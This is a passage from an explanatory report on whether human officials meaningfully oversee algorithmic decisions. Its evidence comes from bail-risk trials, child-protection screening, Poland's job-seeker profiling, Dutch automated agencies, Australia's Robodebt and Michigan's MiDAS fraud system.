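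Which comparison a public body needs depends on the choice it faces. If the law requires an official to decide, the agency should compare her decisions with and without the system, and the experiments there are encouraging. To find out whether her review adds accuracy to a system that could decide alone, the agency should compare the official using the AI with the AI alone, and those results are much less favourable.

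### Newer models and the role of feedback

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since examined generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the numbers, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers.

Here too, people with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but where a study had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Without outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so most cannot show whether the person added anything.

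The AI agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from another company agreed with 83 to 90 percent of the decisions about which papers to include. Because peer review takes time, many of the included experiments probably tested weaker models than an agency could buy in late 2026. If newer models are right more often, officials have to be more careful about overriding them, as the table above shows.

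*AutoAnalysis*, unlike the earlier meta-analysis, found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, and that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. But the researchers tested each feature separately, so other features of the experiments may explain these results. They also did not adjust for the number of tests.

The effect of explanations may depend on whether people learn how their decisions turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants were given the right answer after each case in only ten of them. The typical participant saw about 30 cases in a single session without practice, and so had little chance to learn where the AI was weak.

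Berger and colleagues estimate that human-AI combinations without such feedback did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.17), while those with feedback did slightly better (g = +0.12). Neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers (−0.31 without feedback, +0.30 with it). However, the +0.30 estimate is based on 24 results, and no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not.

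Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what people and AI can achieve together. They may be right about what is possible, but visa officers and benefits caseworkers seldom find out whether their decisions were correct, so the experiments without feedback are closer to their work.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

In laboratory studies, researchers can check every decision against a known correct answer, but for many court cases they can't. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court later learns whether he returned, but if she detains him, nobody can know whether he would have. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's own decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

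Testing an algorithm only on the defendants whom judges released would be misleading. Suppose judges release a defendant with a high risk score only when they know something reassuring about him, such as a new job or a sister who will drive him to court. The high-scoring defendants who were released will then behave better than high-scoring defendants in general, and the algorithm will appear to overestimate the danger.

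Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show how much can depend on the missing outcomes. The share of bail judges who did worse than an algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. The two ends of that range come from assuming either that no detained defendant would have misbehaved if released or that all of them would have.

A randomised trial solves part of the problem. In a hypothetical trial, a judge sees a risk score for 1,000 randomly chosen defendants and no score for another 1,000. Without the score, she releases 750 people, of whom 600 return to court and 150 don't. With the score, she releases 740, of whom 595 return and 145 don't.

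Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would return if released. With the score, the judge released five fewer of these people, so she must have imposed bail on five more who did not need it. She also released five fewer people who failed to return, so one kind of error rose as much as the other fell, and the total did not change. This calculation gives the difference in errors between the two groups, but not the total in either.

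### Bail hearings in Dane County

Researchers ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. For a random half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

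*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases when she had not seen it and in about 75.5 percent when she had. Most of her apparent agreement with the algorithm would therefore have occurred anyway.

Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change her error rate for any of the three risks. An earlier analysis of the trial by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women, whatever their risk, and stricter for men with high scores.

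Decisions would have been worse if the algorithm's recommendations had been followed automatically, without the judge. The algorithm recommended cash bail in roughly 36 percent of cases, while the judge, when deciding without the score, required it in about 25 percent. Following the recommendations would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it, with no clear sign that it would have prevented more misconduct. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only estimate a range for this comparison, because the algorithm did not decide any case in the trial on its own.

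They also found that the judge alone was preferable if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. For failure to appear, the ratio had to be at least 1.63. They tested ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence favoured the algorithm alone.

Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge and made more errors. This was one model from 2024 with one set of instructions, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

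Giving the judge the algorithm's advice thus produced neither synergy nor a measurable augmentation. The 1,891 cases were about 40 percent of those in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method. The best rule they found for when to show a judge the recommendation would show it only for people with several high risk scores. It would have reduced the error rate by just one percentage point.

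### The judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues reached a less favourable view of judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm advised release or detention, and the judges departed from its advice in 18 percent of cases. They overruled 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

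An override can mean that a judge disagrees with the algorithm about who is dangerous, or only that she is more lenient than its designers. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how many defendants would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

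The answer depends partly on what the defendants whom judges detained would have done if released. The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so judges saw similar defendants, but some released far more of them than others. The researchers compared misconduct under stricter and more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given score had gone free.

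The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's ranking would have at the same release rates, an increase of about 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen at random. But 10 percent outperformed the algorithm, which shows that an official can add information to a good prediction.

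The skilled judges were no more lenient or experienced than the rest. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, so an agency could not have identified them from override rates alone. However, they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The more skilled judges also seem to have used different information. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's financial resources, none of which the algorithm considered. The less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

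The city's judges had little chance to learn anything from the defendants. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants and hear from lawyers might find more and better reasons to depart from a score.

The judge did better than the algorithm in Dane County and most judges did worse in the other city, but these results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the full recommendations, including a threshold that led the algorithm to recommend cash bail much more often than the judge imposed it. An algorithm can rank people well and still give poor advice if its threshold is too low. The studies also covered different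 tools, courts and decisions.

Findings from outside the courts are similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who often overruled a test ended up with worse employees. They also cite research showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

### When judges have other aims

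Bail decisions suit this kind of research because judges in the city were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct. At sentencing, a judge may legitimately consider other things, such as how blameworthy the defendant is, so an apparent mistake in prediction may be a deliberate choice.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2022), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges who received risk scores gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and the judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

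This was partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend and therefore get high scores. Courts have traditionally given young people milder sentences because they regard them as less culpable. If accuracy means predicting crime, these overrides were errors. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves another chance would not consider them errors, even if the prediction was accurate.

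Judges may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to prediction, even when it gives them no new information. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduces judges' liability if a released defendant commits a crime, because they can point out that the algorithm advised release.

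### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

The clearest evidence that officials can notice a system's errors comes from child-protection screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For each call, they see a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores that screeners had seen with the ones the model should have produced. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

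The accident provided an unusually good test because the researchers knew which scores were wrong without knowing what later happened to the child. The result also counts against the strongest version of Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, since these screeners were experienced staff handling real calls and did not simply follow the scores they were shown.

But the finding shows only that they rejected wrong scores more often than right ones (c was higher than h), not that their overrides improved decisions overall. To improve on a system that is right 90 percent of the time, officials must reject its wrong outputs at least nine times as often as its right ones. A miscalculated score can also lead to the right recommendation, for example when the screen shows 17 instead of 19 but an investigation is recommended at either score.

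An experienced screener may notice that a score is wrong if it contradicts the caller's account and the family's records. The screener may not notice an error if the model calculates the score correctly but underestimates the danger because nobody recorded an earlier injury. The Allegheny result is therefore better evidence that officials can catch technical faults than that they can catch errors in correctly calculated scores.

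*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a later study by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, compared four years of screeners' decisions with what the tool alone would have decided. Under the tool alone, the share of reports that led to an investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, but the screeners' decisions reduced that gap to 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the tool could not take into account.

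In the hiring and lending experiment described earlier, by contrast, people's overrides did not remove a system's bias. The screeners knew their tool from daily work and had far more information about each case than the participants in that experiment. But the county never let the tool decide alone, so the 20-point figure depends on how the researchers turned scores into hypothetical decisions.

### When the right answer is disputed

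A smaller racial gap does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions. The screeners may have spared Black families needless investigations, or they may have missed some children in danger. To find out which, researchers would need to know what happened in the homes that nobody visited.

Even complete records would not settle the matter, because the Allegheny tool predicts a decision by the authorities, the removal of a child. An investigation gives caseworkers the chance to find grounds for removal. If a high score leads to an investigation and the investigation to a removal, the prediction appears to have been right, even if the family would have managed with some help. A family that nobody investigated may never enter the records, however badly the child was treated.

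Bail research has a milder form of the same problem. Angelova and colleagues count a new arrest as a new crime, but the chance of arrest also depends on where the police patrol. If two people commit the same offence after release and only one is arrested, the judge's decision to release that person counts as a mistake and the decision to release the other counts as a success.

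## How workload, targets and sanctions make review nominal

An official who can catch errors will still catch few if her agency gives her no time to look for them or penalizes her for disagreeing with the system. She keeps her formal power to decide but has less and less opportunity to use it.

### Two minutes a case

A caseworker with seven hours a day for casework can spend 14 minutes on each case if she has 30, and about two minutes if she has 200. If 1 percent of the system's outputs are wrong, the 200 cases contain about two errors.

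Suppose it takes her 90 seconds to read the screen and another ten minutes to do a check that would reveal an error, such as comparing the payslip with the register. With 30 cases a day, she can read and check every one in 345 minutes. With 200, reading the screens takes 300 minutes, and the other 120 allow 12 checks. If she picks those 12 at random, she will find about one error every eight working days, while the system makes 16 or 17 in that time. She can find more by picking cases that look odd, but she will then miss the errors in cases that look normal.

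Rare errors also give her little reason to keep checking, because almost every check finds nothing. The EDPS calls the resulting loss of vigilance well documented among people who supervise automated systems. It cites no study there, but Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency, described earlier, supports the claim. The EDPS also cites a 2017 aviation paper, which notes that time pressure can make automation bias worse. This evidence comes mostly from cockpits and similar settings, so it explains why caseworkers would miss rare errors but does not show how many they miss. It also suggests that a lighter caseload may not be enough, because a caseworker with 14 minutes per file might still stop checking after a month without finding an error.

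Performance targets can penalise officials for checking carefully. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, employees were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without proper review, partly because internal policies and targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS presents this as a problem of the operators' intentions, but by its own account, management shaped those intentions. An employee who reviewed notices carefully to protect claimants would have fallen behind on her targets.

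European data protection guidance, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), warns that organisations cannot escape the GDPR's limits on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". Even without intending to deceive, an agency can reduce human involvement to a formality by letting the queue grow while the number of caseworkers stays the same.

### The cost of an override

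Agreeing with a recommendation usually takes one click, while an override may require a written reason. If writing the reason takes six minutes, a caseworker with 200 cases a day uses time that would have covered almost three other claimants.

A reviewer also risks more blame for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly accepting its recommendation. If she accepts a wrong recommendation, she can point to the system, much as Albright suggests bail judges do, but if she overrides a correct one, the file contains her name and mistaken reasoning. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding an output because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system turns out to have been right.

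If wrongly overriding a recommendation would cause a reviewer four times as much trouble as wrongly accepting one, she protects herself best by accepting every recommendation unless she is more than 80 percent sure it is wrong. She would let through a hold she considers 70 percent likely to be a mistake, and the file would record her agreement.

Agencies have good reasons to ask officials to justify overriding the system. Overrides can introduce more errors than they correct, and an official who acts on a prejudice should have to defend her decision. But officials don't have to justify agreeing with the system. If auditors examine only overrides, they will never find the cases where officials were wrong to agree, and staff will soon notice that only mistaken overrides get them into trouble.

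### Avola and the final say

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an agency has these problems, even when it publishes information about its system. Avola is a Dutch program that helps caseworkers assess whether people qualify for welfare benefits. It applies rules that people wrote and legal experts checked against the law, rather than a model learned from data. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) starts from the entry on Avola in a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms the city uses. The entry stresses that Avola decides nothing automatically and that caseworkers have the final say.

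The study had eight participants: four city employees who manage Avola or oversee the city's algorithms, two from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. None was a caseworker. De Troya and colleagues used their contributions in a safety analysis, a method from industries such as aviation that traces how a failure to act can lead to harm. In one hypothetical scenario, a caseworker approves a wrong recommendation and an eligible person loses benefits. The table separates such hazards from the researchers' findings.

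| Point about Avola | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers have the final say | The city's register entry | Documented rule |
| The register does not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide | The entry and a civil society participant's comment on it | Finding about the register |
| The city did not track error metrics | The city's own impact assessment | Finding |
| Caseworkers may lack time to disagree, and may have to write a justification that quality-assurance staff check | A remark linked to the same participant's comment and introduced with "perhaps" | Hazard |
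| Outdated personal data may lead to a wrong recommendation that the caseworker misses | A data problem raised by an ombudsman employee, which the researchers developed into a scenario | Hazard |

The study therefore doesn't show that caseworkers who use Avola defer to it, or that quality-assurance staff discourage them from disagreeing with it. Its most useful finding comes from the assessment form's question about which error metrics the city used. The answer was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The company that built Avola may have tested it more rigorously, but without a count of errors, the city can't tell whether caseworkers who rarely override Avola have few errors to correct or are missing them.

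### Poland's three profiles

More is known about the working conditions of Polish job counsellors, who used a profiling system from 2014 to 2019. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the scheme, the government introduced profiling at job centres in almost 350 towns and cities because the centres could not help everyone. The ministry wanted to tailor support to each person, but also wanted offices across the country to decide in the same way.

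The system used 24 items of information about each unemployed person. Eight came from registration data, such as age, sex, disability and time out of work. A counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. An algorithm then scored the person's "distance from labour market" and "job readiness" and assigned one of three profiles.

| Profile | Share of the unemployed | "Employment potential" | Help available |
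|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 to 5 percent | Highest | A limited range, including money to start a business |
| II | About two thirds | Average | The widest range |
| III | About 30 percent | Lowest | None of the regular programmes; special or outsourced ones where they existed |

In practice, most people in profile III got little or nothing. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that job centres hardly ever launched the special programmes and that outsourcing was very limited.

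Counsellors could change the profile, but they had to type a justification, and a highlighted warning told them that the software registered all changes, which the ministry could inspect. The ministry's training manual said that counsellors could change a profile when a person's attitude did not match their answers. This presented the override partly as a defence against dishonest claimants. Counsellors would have needed different instructions to guard against the algorithm's errors.

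Counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, according to a 2015 ministry letter cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. AlgorithmWatch, using early statistics, puts the share at just under one in 100. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, which suggests that those counsellors knew how to make changes but very rarely did.

AlgorithmWatch names lack of time as the main reason. In 2014 there was an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and the reform added the profiling interviews without fixing the staff shortage. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less, which leaves at most 15 seconds for each of the counsellor's questions. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some questions.

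Staff also feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned their decision. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Counsellors in those offices therefore lost the decision-making power that the software and the ministry's manual gave them.

The reform also gave job centres financial rewards for placing people in work, which they could use to pay staff bonuses. One manager told employees to "pick raisins", meaning they should give training to motivated people who were almost certain to complete it. Counsellors met people in profile II up to once a week but saw some people in profile III only twice a year. One counsellor described this as a big plus because it left her time for people she could help. Moving someone from profile III to profile II could therefore mean many more appointments with a client who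 might lower the office's results. This gave counsellors another reason not to move people out of profile III, though nobody has measured how much it contributed to the low override rate.

Counsellors nevertheless had considerable influence on the profiles, because they chose which answers to enter. The software offered 22 answers to the question of what made it difficult for the person to take up work, but they did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor would tick "too much competition" for a homeless man if she thought his main problem was the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III regardless of the automatic score. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers, so the person being profiled could not see what the counsellor had ticked.

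Counsellors who made an override had to leave a written justification that the ministry could inspect. They could produce the same change without a justification by choosing a different answer. The controls on overrides therefore gave counsellors a reason to exercise their judgment where neither the ministry nor the unemployed person could easily check it.

Pressure to end the scheme came largely from outside the job centres. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, studied statistics from 100 labour offices and called for a right to appeal against the profile. When the ministry refused to disclose the interview questions and scoring rules, Panoptykon went to court to obtain them and won in 2016. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely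 to end up in profile III. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted it changed.

The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to Poland's constitutional court (Trybunał Konstytucyjny), which ruled unanimously in 2018. According to AlgorithmWatch, the court found a breach of the constitution because the government had decided which data the tool would use, when parliament should have set this out in a statute. The government then proposed an amendment to abolish profiling by December 2019. The objection that succeeded was about who had the authority to make the rules, so the judgment does not show whether a counsellor who had four minutes, and whose override would be logged, was really deciding.

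### What a low override rate shows

The Polish scheme looks like an extreme case of "quasi-automation", Ben Wagner's 2019 term for human decisions shaped by a system's recommendations. An editorial by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, lists conditions to examine: the person's options, the data she gets, whether she has enough time, and the oversight, accountability and liability that come with the decision.

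Polish counsellors could change a profile and had the person's answers, although the EDPS says the system presented its results in a way that made their accuracy hard to judge. Most had only a few minutes, and they had to account for a change but not for accepting the result. An inspector could establish all this without counting overrides.

The count on its own proves much less. With p, c and h again standing for the system's accuracy, the correction rate and the false-override rate, and leaving aside cases in which an official replaces one wrong output with another,

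override rate = (1 − p)c + ph

c is at most the override rate divided by 1 − p, and it reaches that limit only if every override was a correction, so that h is zero. The table shows the limit for the Polish override rate of 0.58 percent, or 5.8 changes per 1,000 profiles.

| Share of profiles that were right (p) | Wrong profiles in 1,000 | Highest possible correction rate (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.42% | 5.8 | 100% |
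| 99% | 10 | 58% |
| 95% | 50 | 12% |
| 90% | 100 | 6% |
| 80% | 200 | 3% |

The same override rate could mean that counsellors caught every error of an excellent system or missed nearly every error of a mediocre one. Telling which is true requires evidence about the system itself.

*Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) concludes that Poland's algorithm for profiling unemployed people failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers misapplied a psychometric model, a statistical method for measuring personal traits. They also defined the main variable badly and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. Such a tool is unlikely to have classified 994 people in 1,000 correctly, although nobody can calculate its exact accuracy because "employment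 potential" has no agreed true value to check a profile against.

The job centres accepted over 99 percent of the tool's results even though most of them wanted it changed, which also suggests that their review was nominal. This is weaker evidence than the methodological criticism, because some centres may have objected mainly to the limits on help for each profile and not to the classifications. Together with the short interviews and the managers' prohibitions, it makes nominal review a much better explanation for the high acceptance rate than an excellent system.

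Psychology alone would not fully explain why review becomes nominal. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, observes that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automation. Her study of the Polish system identifies four sets of factors that influence how staff oversee it: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training on automation bias would not have given a counsellor more time for the interview or lifted her manager's ban on overrides.

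An override rate several times higher can be just as ambiguous. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. If one rating in ten was wrong, the officers corrected at most half of the errors. If one in 50 was wrong, they could have corrected all of them, but at least three in five of their overrides would have been mistakes.

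## When the system replaces the decision and the staff

The police officers who use VioGén can at least disagree with a rating before it takes effect. In other agencies, no official sees an ordinary case. A supplanted decision is one that officials used to make but a system now makes in practice. Those officials can keep their jobs and their formal role in the decision for years afterwards.

### From case managers to system designers

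*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how this happened at two Dutch agencies. Until the mid-1960s, the officials who awarded student grants knew most of their applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They had great freedom and did not always use it well. They gave women less than men, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education.

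The first computers stored records and printed letters. To print standard letters, the department had to sort cases into standard categories, which required collecting standard facts. Each automated step required officials to standardise the one before it. By the early 1980s an official could do little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal, although she was still formally responsible for it. In 1986 a detailed new statute confirmed the change. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Ten years later students were starting to enter their own data, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too.

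| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's part in a single case | Full | Partial | None |
| What the computer does | Stores data | Assesses cases | Carries out and controls the whole process |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Dutch student grants | Until the mid-1960s, then less and less | Formally from 1986 | Gradually from about 1996 |

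Dutch traffic fines changed faster. A police officer who stopped a speeding driver could once give only a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. From 1990, cameras recorded most violations and a computer sent out fixed fines. The new law made no allowance for missing signs, so they were no longer grounds for reducing a fine.

Designers now made the choices that officials no longer made. They had to interpret vague terms in the statute and decide which registers to connect. In the student grant system, they translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. A designer who misreads a rule causes errors in every case the system applies it to, not just in one official's cases.

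Bovens and Zouridis do not regret the loss of the old arrangement. The software cannot take the student's car into account, and they cite research in which expert systems improved the legal quality of decisions. They limit their argument to large agencies that apply "if/then" laws to thousands of similar cases, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way.

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that computers at large Dutch agencies made 77 percent of child benefit decisions in 2014 and decide about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The tax decision also sets a person's official income, which other agencies use for means-tested benefits, so an error can affect decisions at agencies that never checked the figure.

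Other researchers doubt that discretion disappears from the front line. Aurélien Buffat's *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (2015) contrasts this "curtailment thesis" with an "enablement thesis", that technology gives frontline workers and citizens more ways to act. A caseworker who can call up a claimant's whole payment history may find grounds for an exception that she would have missed in a paper file. Zouridis and colleagues also cite Dutch studies that found inspectors behaving strategically to protect their freedom, and officials whose discretion was hidden but intact. The Polish job counsellors did something similar when they chose their answers to get the profile they wanted.

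*Digital Discretion*, a review of this literature, suggests that digital tools can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. The student grants fit that description because women got the same as men, but nobody phoned the students to ask how they were doing.

Both theses can be right because they apply to different cases. An official can steer a system through the facts she enters, but only while she is the one entering them. The enablement thesis hardly applies to the families in the 77 percent, whose claims no official handled.

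### Robodebt: what the agency removed

Australia's Department of Human Services had for years compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Compliance officers treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if they could not resolve the difference, required the employer to provide exact payment details. The department raised debts only after these checks.

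*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, describes the process that replaced these checks from 2015. Software picked out 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. A letter told the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy. If she did not reply, did not explain it, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided her earnings evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often a full year. Where the average exceeded the amount she could earn without losing benefit, the department treated her as overpaid.

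An invented case shows the error. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half, when she earns nothing. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing. But the software averages the A$26,000 her employer reported for the year to A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been A$450 lower in each of the 13 fortnights she received it, so the software calculates a debt of A$5,850. The scheme also provided for a 10 percent penalty, which adds A$585.

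Averaging gives the right answer only for someone with steady earnings throughout the period. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report for the Commission, points out that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. Averaging was also against the law, which based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight.

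The department no longer had to establish that a debt existed; the recipient had to disprove it. This sometimes required payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Only 40 percent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could expect to base most debts on averages. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online system. From September 2016, it was sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

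Accounts differ on how much staff review remained. The EDPS says employees still had to review the notices. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* reports that the department planned to handle most cases entirely online and to reduce, or preferably avoid, involvement by its own staff. It deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off its letters and told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. The Commission worked from the department's own emails and briefs, so its account of the design is more reliable. Staff involvement also varied across the scheme's several versions, which Services Australia, the department's successor, lists under different names.

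In the manual version of 2015, employees handled cases themselves but still relied on the employer's figure when a recipient did not respond. They no longer routinely made inquiries to the employer, which could have exposed a false debt. Returning officials to the process would have achieved little unless the department also restored those inquiries and the time to make them.

People had made the decisive choices before the first letter went out. The social services department's own lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the statute. The next year's Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of six people referred to it over the scheme had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that one of the two, Mark Withnell, had intentionally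 misled officers of the social services department in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Bovens and Zouridis had asked who holds the designers of such systems to account, but the choice that mattered here was about policy, and the officials who made it concealed it from the people who were supposed to check it.

The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, when it was about to settle a court case over the practice. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* also reports A$971 million in costs to government agencies and A$112 million in compensation, with more than half the recipients getting less than A$300 each.

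### Michigan's fraud findings

Robodebt raised debts, but a system in Michigan went further and issued findings of fraud. The state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claims, including old ones, with wage reports from employers. Like Robodebt, it spread earnings evenly, in this case over the weeks of a quarter. When the figures differed, it sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using, and gave them about ten days to reply. If they didn't, the system could automatically record a finding of fraud. The person then had to repay the benefit along with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

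Fraud requires intent. A payroll record can show that someone received too much but not why, and someone who misunderstood a form has not committed fraud. In the cleaner's case, inferring fraud from the record alone would mean going straight from "register shows €1,180" to "she lied". An official can at least ask her about the difference before drawing that conclusion.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 percent. Of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone, 85 percent were wrong. An earlier review of 22,427 such findings found an error rate of 93 percent, the figure people usually quote.

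Staff had some involvement in the other 22,589 findings, but 44 percent of those were also wrong, so having an employee involved did not make a fraud finding reliable. The error rate was about half that of findings made without staff, but staff may not have caused the difference. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and "some involvement" could mean very little.

The agency also laid off more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff, around the time the system went live. That left fewer people to answer the phone or examine disputed findings. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people the system had wrongly accused.

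### Capacity and skill

Suppose 100 officials handle 30 cases a day each, 3,000 in all. The agency automates the work and keeps ten of the officials as monitors. If the system fails, those ten can decide 300 cases a day by hand, and the other 2,700 people wait. If the failure lasts two working weeks, the backlog reaches 27,000 cases.

This also makes it harder to switch off a faulty system. A supervisor who suspects that 5 percent of the day's decisions are wrong must either let about 150 errors through or leave 2,700 people without a decision. With 100 officials, stopping the system would only have slowed the agency's work for a day. The AI Act requires providers to build in a way to stop a high-risk system, but whether anyone is willing to use it depends partly on how many people the agency still employs.

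Correcting past errors also takes staff. At 30 cases a day each, 100 reviewers could review Michigan's 62,784 fraud findings in 21 working days. Ten would need 209 days, most of a working year, even if they did nothing else.

Real agencies can be close to this example. If Dutch tax officials handle one return in ten, an office with just enough staff for that work would face ten times its normal load if the system failed completely. A tax office can postpone assessments for some weeks, but a benefits office can't delay payments to people who need the money for rent. Rebuilding capacity quickly is also hard. When the online part of Australia's Robodebt failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of staff on short-term contracts and through labour-hire firms just to handle enquiries.

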